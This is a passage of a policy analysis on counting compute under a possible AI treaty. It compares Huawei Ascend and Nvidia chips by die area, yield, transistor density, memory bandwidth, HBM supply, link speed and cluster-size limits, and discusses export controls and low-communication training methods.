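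Part of the American advantage comes from denser manufacturing. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes the 950's dies on its N+3 process, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC makes Rubin on N3P, which fits 224 million. The B300 uses an older TSMC process. If that process is about as dense as TSMC's N5, at roughly 138 million, the B300 has only 1.2 times the 950DT's density but twice its FP8 speed per square millimetre. Most of its lead would then come from design efficiency and clock speed, which can't be determined from die area. CSET found that a faster clock added 40 trillion operations per second to the 910B, an eighth of the first 910's total.

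The error grows with Nvidia's next generation. The table assumes that Rubin's compute dies have the same total area as the B300's.

| Counting rule | 950DTs per B300 | 950DTs per Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Area × transistor density | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| FP8 speed | 4.4 | 16.9 |

An American operator could replace a million B300s with a million Rubins, nearly quadruple its FP8 speed and still report the same chip area. A Chinese fleet of 950DTs with the same total area would have an eighth of the Rubin fleet's speed.

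### Wafers, good dies and finished chips

A cap on wafers would limit new production, because it cannot measure chips that are already installed. It also counts silicon that never becomes a working chip. Specks and printing faults ruin some of the dies on every wafer, and the share that works is called the yield. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins a die, then:

good dies per wafer = dies per wafer × e^(−*dA*)

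Here *d* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of one die. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so a smaller share of them work. In an Epoch AI example, 70% of the 137 mm² dies for a Huawei phone chip work. That implies about 0.0026 defects per mm², and at that density only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The formula gives 35% for the 950's 400 mm² dies.

The next table uses that defect rate for SMIC and an illustrative rate of 0.001 for TSMC. It estimates how many dies fit on a round wafer 300 mm across and assumes that none are ruined in packaging.

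| Chip and defects per mm² | Dies per wafer | Yield | Finished chips | FP8 speed per wafer (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, 0.0026 | 143 | 35% | 25 | 26 |
| Ascend 950DT, 0.001 | 143 | 67% | 48 | 50 |
| Nvidia B300, 0.001 | 60 | 43% | 13 | 58 |

At equal defect rates, a Chinese wafer would provide 86% of the speed of an American one, because the 950's small dies are less likely to have defects than Nvidia's large ones. At the higher defect rate, it would provide 45%. Under an equal wafer cap, China would therefore lose almost half its chips to its factories' higher defect rate. The real loss is probably smaller, since makers can switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the die as a slower grade.

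The penalty would also shrink as SMIC improved. If SMIC cut its defect rate from 0.0026 to 0.001, China could make 90% more chips from the same number of wafers, which would loosen the cap on China. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's yields to rise and pointed out that small gains would add a lot of output.

Counting good dies instead would remove the penalty, but the parties would have to define "good". A die with a quarter of its cores switched off can be rejected for one product and still be acceptable for another. Good dies can also sit in storage. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, a total of about 2.5 million dies. The chips they expected Huawei to ship that year needed only about 1.5 million dies, some of which came from TSMC. Huawei didn't have enough high-bandwidth memory to finish the rest.

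A wafer cap would count those spare dies against China's limit immediately, although they can't compute anything until someone packages them. A cap on finished chips would leave them out, and China could then add hundreds of thousands of chips quickly once it obtained the memory. Declaring loose dies separately, which a chip count requires anyway, would avoid both problems.

### Counting transistors

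Denser processes fit more transistors into the same area, so a treaty could count transistors instead of area. This would correct only part of the error. In the earlier table, it raises the B300's rate from 2.1 to 2.6, but a rate based on FP8 speed would be 4.4.

It also replaces a measurement that anyone can repeat with one whose result depends on the method. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), Ahmad and Wagner's laboratory opened a Huawei Kirin 9030 phone chip, cut thin slices through it and examined them with an electron microscope. It found that N+3's standard cells, the small blocks from which designers build logic circuits, are 228 nanometres high and that the transistor gates are 57 nanometres apart. A weighted average of the densities of two common circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a storage element (40%), gave 113.4 million transistors per mm².

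Huawei uses a different formula. Tingbo He (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, divides 2 by the gate spacing times the cell height. With the measurements above:

2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm) = 154 million transistors per mm²

That is 36% higher for the same process. The choice of formula hardly affects a comparison if both sides use the same one, but each government would prefer the lower figure for its own chips.

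Neither figure is the number of transistors on a real chip. Designers leave gaps for wiring, and Tingbo He gives the area utilization of Huawei's phone chips as 68%. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin's on-chip memory reached only 59% to 66% of its theoretical density. Inspectors would need the maker's design files to get an exact total, and companies guard those files closely.

A transistor count would also include circuits that do no arithmetic. Huawei enlarged the main on-chip memory from 32 MB on the first 910 to 192 MB on the 910B. At the usual six transistors per bit, the increase took about 8 billion transistors. The extra memory should help the chip run closer to its peak speed, but it does not raise that peak.

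### Weighting area by process

A simpler repair is to multiply each die's area by an agreed weight for the process that made it:

weighted area = sum over dies of (area × process weight)

If N+3 has a weight of 1, transistor density alone would give the B300's process a weight of about 1.2 and Rubin's N3P about 2. Inspectors would have to identify the process, but would not have to count transistors. Observers had guessed that the Kirin 9030 used a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre one or an improved version of SMIC's previous process. TechInsights, a company that analyses chips, identified it as N+3 by measuring the chip's internal structure (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025).

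Identifying a chip's process takes more skill than measuring a die's edges, and a single dimension can be misleading. The finest wires on N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres on an Intel chip made with the much more advanced 18A process. TSMC's N6 is denser than its predecessor, N7, although TSMC did not directly shrink the spacing between features. A chip's name doesn't identify its process either, because Huawei could build a 910C with dies from TSMC or SMIC.

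Weights based on density would still leave most of the error. To match FP8 speed, the B300's silicon would need a weight of about 2 and Rubin's about 8. Those weights are FP8 speed per square millimetre, so they would be different for BF16 or FP4. The parties would again be rating each chip by its speed in an agreed format, with an extra measurement to dispute.

### Stacked logic

All these calculations assume that a chip has one layer of logic. Huawei's LogicFolding spreads a circuit across two or more layers, bonded face to face with very fine connections. The first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in a phone in September 2026. Die photographs described in 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show two stacked dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm. The chip covers 121 mm² but contains 241 mm² of silicon.

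Huawei's own density figures show that a cap based on flat area would undercount the transistors in stacked chips. Tingbo He reports a rise from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm² without a new manufacturing process. The transistors are no smaller, but Huawei divides the total in both layers by the area of one. Ahmad and Wagner point out that this figure is therefore not comparable with a manufacturer's normal density, and that the same method would make American stacked chips look much denser too.

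A flat-area rule would help the United States first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies, while Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until the 990, around 2030. If Feynman has two full layers of logic and covers the same flat area as a B300, it would contain 3,400 mm² of silicon but count as only 1,700 mm². Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per mm² of flat area, compared with 137 million for the 2028 single-layer Ascend.

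The obvious correction is to add up the area of every layer. Inspectors would need to see inside the package, either by cutting a sample or possibly with X-rays, which Ahmad and Wagner used to estimate the size of dies in a stack of memory. They would also need a rule for classifying what each layer contains. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, one die does the core computing and the other is mostly cache and input-output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). If the treaty counted only logic layers, the second die would not count toward the cap, even though it leaves more room for arithmetic on the first. Counting every layer could include ordinary memory, which Huawei and Nvidia both hope to stack directly on logic.

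The two layers of the Kirin may also come from different SMIC processes, so a weighted-area rule would need two weights for one chip. Even if inspectors counted all the silicon, the count would not capture the speed gained from stacking, which shortens the distances signals travel. Tingbo He credits LogicFolding with raising the phone chip's top clock speed by nearly 13%.

A wafer cap would handle stacking better, since every layer has to come from a wafer, but dies lost to defects would use up part of the cap. A stack of two dies works only if both are good. If a factory bonds dies without testing them, then at the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from small phone dies would work, compared with fewer than 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of that loss.

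## Capping memory bandwidth and capacity

Die area and rated speed describe the silicon that does the arithmetic, but a chip generating text for a user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. A treaty could therefore cap each fleet's total memory bandwidth or total memory capacity instead. One Nvidia B300 counts as two Ascend 950DTs by memory bandwidth, compared with almost seven by FP4 speed.

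### Why a fast chip waits for data

To generate one token, a chip has to read every active parameter of the model from memory, and it performs only two operations with each. When the chip processes a prompt, it has all the prompt's tokens at once, so it can apply each parameter it reads to every one of them.

Engineers express this with the roofline rule, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses to explain why chips often fall short of their advertised speed:

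attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

In FP4, each parameter takes half a byte, so writing text for one user involves four operations per byte read. A B300 reads 8 trillion bytes per second, which allows 32 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of its FP4 peak. Processing a 2,000-token prompt involves 8,000 operations per byte, enough for the chip to run at full speed.

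Operators can also serve many users at once, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token. The table gives attainable speeds in trillions of FP4 operations per second.

| Job | Operations per byte | B300 | 950DT | 950PR | 950DTs per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text for one user | 4 | 32 | 16 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Writing text for 250 users at once | 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,007 | 1,600 | 4.0 |
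| Reading a 2,000-token prompt | 8,000 | 13,500 | 2,007 | 1,784 | 6.7 |

The 950DT reaches its peak speed at about 500 operations per byte, the 950PR at about 1,100 and the B300 at about 1,700. Below 500, memory bandwidth limits all three chips, and the B300 is only twice as fast as the 950DT. Above 500, the B300's lead over the 950DT grows until the B300 reaches its peak.

The 250-user row is optimistic because it counts only the model's parameters. Each user also has a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results from the conversation so far. The chip rereads this cache for every token and can't share it between users. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the cache can be as large as the model in long conversations. If the 250 caches together held as much data as the parameters, the job would involve only about 500 operations per byte, and the B300's lead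 would fall back to about two.

Real chips don't always reach the roofline either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured four Nvidia chips generating text for a single user with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The H100 achieved 27% of its peak bandwidth, and the much smaller L4 achieved 81%. An H100 has the rated bandwidth of 11 L4s, but on this job it did the work of fewer than four. Data centres usually serve many users at once, so the shortfall there is probably smaller. Still, a bandwidth rating can overstate the faster chip's advantage, just as a peak-speed rating can.

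### Exchange rates by bandwidth and capacity

The next table shows how many of each Huawei chip count as one B300.

| Unit | 950DT | 950PR | 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 6.7 | 7.6 | no FP4 |
| BF16 speed | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Memory capacity | 2.0 (3.0 for the 96 GB version) | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Huawei's chips have more memory bandwidth and capacity relative to their arithmetic speed than Nvidia's do. The 950DT can read 2 bytes for every thousand FP4 operations it can perform, and the B300 can read 0.6. The Chinese fleet therefore looks larger under a memory unit than under an arithmetic one. By Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026, Nvidia's output is 26 times Huawei's in H100-equivalents. If a quarter of Nvidia's chips are Rubins, Nvidia's output is about 18 times Huawei's in bandwidth and 9 times in capacity.

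Suppose each side may hold the equivalent of a million B300s, and the United States holds exactly that many. Under a bandwidth cap, China could hold two million 950DTs, which have 30% of the American fleet's FP4 speed. Under an FP4 cap, it could hold 6.7 million, which have 3.4 times the American fleet's bandwidth. China would therefore do better under a cap on arithmetic speed, and the United States under a cap on memory. China could get more FP4 speed under a bandwidth cap by choosing 950PRs instead. It could hold five million of them, with 66% of the American fleet's FP4 speed.

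One advantage of bandwidth is that it doesn't depend on the number format. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that a comparison by bandwidth gives the same result in FP4 and FP8. It adds that H100s and H200s, which have no 4-bit arithmetic, can store a model in FP4 and calculate in FP8. Storing the model in FP4 still reduces the amount of data the chips have to read.

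Capacity is a weaker unit than bandwidth. It determines whether a model fits in memory and how many users' caches fit beside it. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the hardware limits on generating text, calculates that one large model needs at least 385 GB, which takes two 288 GB B300s or three 144 GB 950DTs. But Rubin also has 288 GB, so an American operator could replace every B300 with a Rubin without changing its total capacity. The new fleet would have 2.6 times the FP4 speed and at least 2.4 times the bandwidth.

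The bandwidth rate of two won't last either, because one Rubin has the bandwidth of about five 950DTs. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman thought Chinese chips might match Western ones on bandwidth within a generation, since bandwidth was growing about 24% a year in China and 13% elsewhere. They warned that export controls on memory could prevent this.

### The H20

Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market, to comply with American export rules that limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's speed. Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out that its memory is faster and larger than the H100's, at 96 GB against 80.

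The resulting chip, the H20, was poor for training but very good for running models. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that it outperforms the H100 by 20% at inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives the same figure for peak output and reports a 25% shorter wait between tokens when the chip serves few users. These findings are probably not independent. IFP takes its figure from a November 2023 SemiAnalysis article, which probably relied on specifications rather than tests of chips in service.

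A cap measured in TPP would count an H20 as 0.15 of an H100. If the chip does 1.2 times an H100's work at inference, the cap undercounts its inference capacity by a factor of eight. IFP estimated in April 2025 that China already had about a million H20s. The cap would count them as 150,000 H100s, but at that ratio they could do the inference work of 1.2 million.

Chips with slow arithmetic can still train large models. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, said it trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP calculated that this run of 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s, and concluded that Tencent had probably used more chips. Faster inference also helps developers build new models, because they use inference to generate synthetic training data and reinforcement learning rollouts.

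IFP recommended making memory bandwidth a criterion in export controls. Soon afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that on 9 April 2025 the US government had begun requiring a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to press reports summarised by TrendForce (2025), Intel told customers that the thresholds were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, or 1,700 GB/s combined. Even Huawei's 950PR, at 1,600 GB/s, would exceed the memory threshold.

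Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments (Nvidia 2025). In July 2025, Washington signalled that it might allow sales, which Fortune (2025) describes as part of a trade truce, but Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip. By August 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China. But American officials kept the bandwidth criterion. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales limits a chip's memory bandwidth as well as its TPP.

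### High-bandwidth memory as the capped quantity

A treaty could limit how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each side acquires, instead of rating each chip's memory. Few companies make HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply Nvidia, while China has one large producer, CXMT, and a smaller one, XMC. Inspectors could count the memory as it left these factories, and the MIRI draft would already have them monitor HBM production. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies this by citing the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need.

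Epoch AI estimates that HBM is now the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, only 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM to use, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

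A cap on HBM would therefore limit Huawei's production effectively, but equal amounts of HBM would not give the two sides equally capable fleets. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much arithmetic speed per gigabyte as Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM, and that the ratio will reach nine by 2028. Bandwidth per gigabyte is almost the same on both sides this year, but Nvidia's should be 2.9 times Huawei's by 2028. Because memory is scarce, Nvidia is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with as little as 192 GB. An HBM cap would give Nvidia another reason to increase arithmetic speed per gigabyte.

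Counting stacks would be worse than counting gigabytes. A B300 and a 910C built with the 16 GB stacks from Huawei's stockpile both have eight stacks, but the B300's stacks hold more than twice as much data and deliver two and a half times the bandwidth.

The bigger problem is that half of Huawei's 2026 chips, the 950PRs, may contain no standard HBM. In a photograph said to show a 950PR, the memory modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM, which must sit right beside them. Epoch AI thinks the substitute is probably similar to LPDDR, which CXMT already makes in quantity, though it could be a custom hybrid. If the 950PRs do lack standard HBM, a cap on it would miss all 750,000 of this year's units. They account for about two fifths of the total arithmetic speed of Huawei's 2026 output and just over half of its memory capacity.

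American companies could use the same gap. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses graphics memory instead of HBM, and its FP4 speed of 2 petaFLOP/s and bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s are close to the 950PR's. Epoch AI suspects that American AI companies already use it to read prompts.

The treaty should therefore define memory by its performance. A definition based on the name would cover the 950PR today, but Huawei could stop calling its memory HBM. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* offers a partial model, since it sets a limit of 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre without mentioning any product. That works for memory sold separately. For finished accelerators, a designer could get under a density limit by spreading the same memory over a larger area, so a cap should count each accelerator's total bandwidth across all types of memory. Laboratories can measure this, and the January 2026 rule already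 requires the measurement for every shipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

### How much weight memory deserves

Scher and colleagues base their H100-equivalent on arithmetic speed because they judge that memory matters less than operations per second, although their definition of a chip cluster also includes a memory limit. This is reasonable for their main aim, which is to prevent large training runs. Training processes many tokens at once, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

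That argument is less convincing for a cap on everything a fleet does. IFP cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that inference grew from 10% to 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips in the six or seven years to February 2024. It also cites a forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much compute as training by 2026. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) identifies memory and latency as the main bottlenecks in inference, and finds that reasoning models and long inputs and outputs make them worse. Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference. In the earlier example with 10 trillion tokens of rollouts, generating the rollouts took 77% of the operations. It would take an even larger share of the chips' time, because chips perform fewer operations per second when generating tokens than when training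 on them.

The fair exchange rate depends on how the chips spend their time. If *s* is the share of a B300's time that goes to work limited by bandwidth, and the rest goes to FP4 work limited by arithmetic, then:

950DTs per B300 = 2.0 × *s* + 6.7 × (1 − *s*)

If time is split evenly between arithmetic-limited and bandwidth-limited work, the rate is 4.4. If 80% of the time goes to bandwidth-limited work, the rate is 2.9. In the 80% case, a TPP cap, which uses a rate of 6.2, would let China keep about twice as many chips as it needed to match the American fleet, while a bandwidth cap would let it keep about 30% too few. Bandwidth is the more accurate unit once *s* exceeds about two thirds. If the arithmetic-limited work is in FP8, the rate for that work falls from 6.7 to 4.4, and TPP is too generous to China at any value of *s*.

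Inspectors would have trouble establishing *s* because it differs from the share of inference. Inference includes reading prompts, which is usually limited by arithmetic. Operators can also change *s* without changing the hardware, by serving more users at once or by using separate groups of chips to read prompts and generate text.

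## Capping the links between chips and the size of clusters

Training a large model also depends on the links between chips, because thousands of chips have to share the work. A treaty could therefore cap the speed of the links, or the number of chips that fast links join into one scale-up domain. Huawei's domains have more chips than Nvidia's, but the chips are slower, so a limit that barely affects one fleet can severely restrict the other.

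### Why training needs fast links

Developers divide a training run in several ways at once. They split each layer across a few chips, which combine partial results several times per layer. In mixture-of-experts models, chips also send every token to the chips that hold the parts of the model that will process it. Both kinds of traffic are heavy and constant, so developers try to keep them inside a scale-up domain. Across the slower network between domains, they mostly use data parallelism, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data and the groups average their corrections after every step.

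Even data parallelism needs a lot of bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate how much for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. The model has 405 billion parameters, each correction takes 2 bytes, and a step took about 6.2 seconds:

link speed per group = 405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

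A group of chips that only serves users exchanges just text with the outside world, which takes about 85 KB/s by the same estimate. Training needs roughly 1.5 million times as much bandwidth, so a limit on links could in principle stop large training runs while leaving chatbots running.

A large run doesn't need many domains, though. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, started training a mixture-of-experts model in August on eleven of Nvidia's 72-chip systems. Marin planned to perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about three months.

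### Two ways to build a domain

Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in a single rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 12 racks, with four more racks for the switches that connect them. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's system with the GB200 version of the NVL72. Huawei's uses about five times as many chips, each a third as fast. In total, it has 1.7 times the 16-bit speed, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but it draws about four times the power.

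Huawei's later domains are much larger. The Atlas 950 can hold 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets, and Huawei scheduled it for the end of 2026. The Atlas 960E, which Huawei described in September, reaches about the same speed with up to 4,096 Ascend 960s. Where the makers give no total speed, the figure in the table is the speed of one chip multiplied by the number of chips.

| Domain | Chips | 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | Memory (TB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
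|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 14 | 576 |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 (preliminary) | 72 | 288 | 21 | 1,380 to 1,580 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 300 | 49 | 1,230 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 4,480 | 1,152 | 32,800 |
| Huawei Atlas 960E, full size | 4,096 | about 4,000 (estimated) | up to 1,000 | 32,800 or more |

A full Atlas 950 has more than twice the combined rated 16-bit speed of all eleven systems in the Marin run. But a Rubin rack nearly matches the speed of CloudMatrix 384 with less than a fifth of the chips.

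Nvidia keeps its domains small partly by choice. In 2022 it announced a domain of 256 H100s but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, this was because the optical links made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those drawbacks with CloudMatrix 384, which needs 6,912 optical transceivers (devices that convert electrical signals to light and back).

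### Limits on domain size and on link speed

If a treaty limited every domain to 72 chips, Nvidia's customers would not have to change anything. Huawei would have to divide a full Atlas 950 into 114 domains, each with a 16-bit speed of 39 petaFLOP/s, or 14% of a Rubin rack's. Huawei would need almost 300 chips in a domain to match one rack of B300s. Limiting the total speed of a domain would be fairer. For example, a ceiling of 300 petaFLOP/s would allow a Rubin rack or about 550 of the top-grade 950DTs.

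A limit on the speed of each chip's links would affect Nvidia more. Counting both directions, a B300 has 1.8 TB/s of link bandwidth within its domain and a 950DT has about 2 TB/s. If a treaty allowed 600 GB/s per chip, both would lose about two thirds of their bandwidth. But the B300 does four times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so it would have a quarter as much bandwidth per operation as the 950DT and would spend more time waiting for data.

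How much this matters depends on how developers divide the work. When chips route tokens to different parts of a model, traffic grows with the number of tokens each chip processes, so a faster chip needs a faster link. When chips split a single layer, each exchanges about the same amount of data no matter how many share the work. A large group of Ascends would then need links about as fast as those in a small group of B300s to finish in the same time, and the limit would slow both.

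Link bandwidth is a poor unit for capping a whole fleet. By this measure, one B300 counts as 0.9 of a 950DT. A cap equal to a million B300s would let China keep about 900,000 950DTs, which together would have little more than a fifth of the American fleet's 16-bit speed.

### The American limit of 2022

The United States has already tried regulating link speed. Its export rule of October 2022 covered chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links with a total bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, so Nvidia cut the chip's link bandwidth from 600 to 400 GB/s, without slowing its AI arithmetic, and sold the result to China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way, cutting link bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s.

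DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Scher and colleagues put the run at 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the state of the art in August 2025. To work around the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers gave up 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores to communication and designed the model so that each token travelled to only a few servers. But a capable company could do this engineering once and then reuse it.

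In October 2023 the US government dropped link speed as a criterion and relied on arithmetic speed and chip area instead. According to CSET, officials believed that chips built to stay under the old thresholds could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

This is good evidence against mild limits on links, but much weaker evidence against strict ones. A single H800 still had more link bandwidth than a group of 128 chips needed for data parallelism in the Llama example. The treaty proposals would allow a tiny fraction of that.

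### Training over slow links

Since then, researchers have found ways to train with far less communication. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Exchanging changes every 30 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic thirtyfold, and the groups can also compress what they send.

Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, and conventionally trained models averaged 64.4%.

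The largest published training run over the ordinary internet used even slower connections. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant could download at 500 Mbit/s and upload at 110 Mbit/s. Participants alternated between calculating for 20 minutes and exchanging compressed changes to the model for about 70 seconds, so their chips were calculating 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run of the same kind with a 10-billion-parameter model.

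The finished Covenant model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly ahead of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6%, but it was behind on several other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that the method works but gives little evidence of whether it could produce a leading model. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the model formula, half the MIRI draft's limit and a sixth of DeepSeek-V3's total.

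The savings also have limits. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that combining changes less often makes the combined update worse. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a small model did slightly worse when the developers split its training among 16 groups instead of eight. Compressing each number to 4 bits raised the model's error by 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Lidin and colleagues used 2 bits, apparently without such damage, because each participant sent only the largest changes and saved the rest for later rounds. Google's team matched conventional training at up to 9 billion parameters, but nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of the largest models.

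These methods also let developers combine different chips. Google's team mixed two generations of its own processors in one run and got results as good as when the faster groups of chips waited for the slower ones. If this also works with Nvidia and Huawei hardware, Chinese developers could train one model on both their old H800s and new Ascends, and capping the size of either cluster would not limit the size of the run.

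A cap on cluster size therefore limits training less each year. A developer could divide its chips among many small sites, each below the threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this compute structuring. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) accepts that developers might be able to train frontier-scale models without large data centres. A cap on a country's total chips would still bind, because splitting them up doesn't reduce the count.

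### The 25 Gbit/s test

Any limit on clusters needs a rule for when separate machines count as one. The MIRI draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared, monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues list the NVL72 and CloudMatrix 384 as examples. Both would exceed the 16 H100-equivalent threshold many times over, and classifying them would not require measuring their links.

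The bandwidth test therefore matters only for chips at separate sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the threshold of 25 Gbit/s is slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. The threshold would easily catch conventional training. One group in the Llama example needed 131 GB/s, about 42 times the threshold (25 Gbit/s is 3.125 GB/s).

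The bandwidth threshold would miss low-communication training. The connections of all 20 Covenant participants total about 12 Gbit/s, half the threshold. Each participant's eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so the draft would cover those sites individually. If the sites were slightly smaller, inspectors would have to rely on the third condition and prove that the machines were working together. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because one low enough to catch Covenant would also catch ordinary broadband.

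MIRI dealt with this by changing a different part of the definition, so that a cluster now also counts if it has more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run at frontier scale and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments.

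The memory limit treats the two fleets differently, however. The table shows how many chips of each type an owner could keep unmonitored.

| Chip | Limit by TPP | Limit by memory | Chips allowed | Their 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Ascend 950DT (144 GB) | 28 | 8 | 8 | 4.4 |

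The added limit changes nothing for the B300 but cuts the 950DT's allowance from 28 chips to eight. This does little harm if the clusters exempt from monitoring hold a negligible share of each fleet. If negotiators used the same definition to cap larger clusters, Chinese operators could fairly object.

### Confining chips to small groups

A treaty could physically restrict the clusters that chips can form, instead of deciding which chips form a cluster. Scher and Thiergart propose "pods" of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and only 1 Mbit/s between pods. They adapted the idea from an earlier proposal to manufacture chips that work only with a fixed set of others. Their version uses network equipment, so it would also work for chips already in service. Inspectors could check it with cameras and visits, without seeing any code or data.

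The limit is meant to slow even low-communication training. If developers could exchange a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, a pod training the Llama model would need about 13 MB/s. A link of 1 Mbit/s, or 125 KB/s, would slow that training about a hundredfold and still exceed the 85 KB/s that serving needs. Loading the model over that link would take 75 days, so operators would have to switch on a fast connection briefly, perhaps every 48 hours.

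The margin is smaller than a factor of a hundred suggests. If the Covenant run's 70-second exchanges lengthened in proportion to the drop in link speed, they would take between two and ten hours at 1 Mbit/s, and the run would be roughly 7 to 28 times slower. Pods of 128 chips would finish their calculations sooner than Covenant's small sites and so lose more time waiting for exchanges, but better compression would reduce the loss. Scher and Thiergart call their numbers illustrative and based them on data parallelism alone.

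*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between racks with ones that carry about 100 MB/s, or attaching devices to verify that traffic stays below about 100 KB/s. Only the 100 KB/s limit would do much to slow training, because Covenant's participants uploaded at about 14 MB/s, and the same method would work easily within 100 MB/s.

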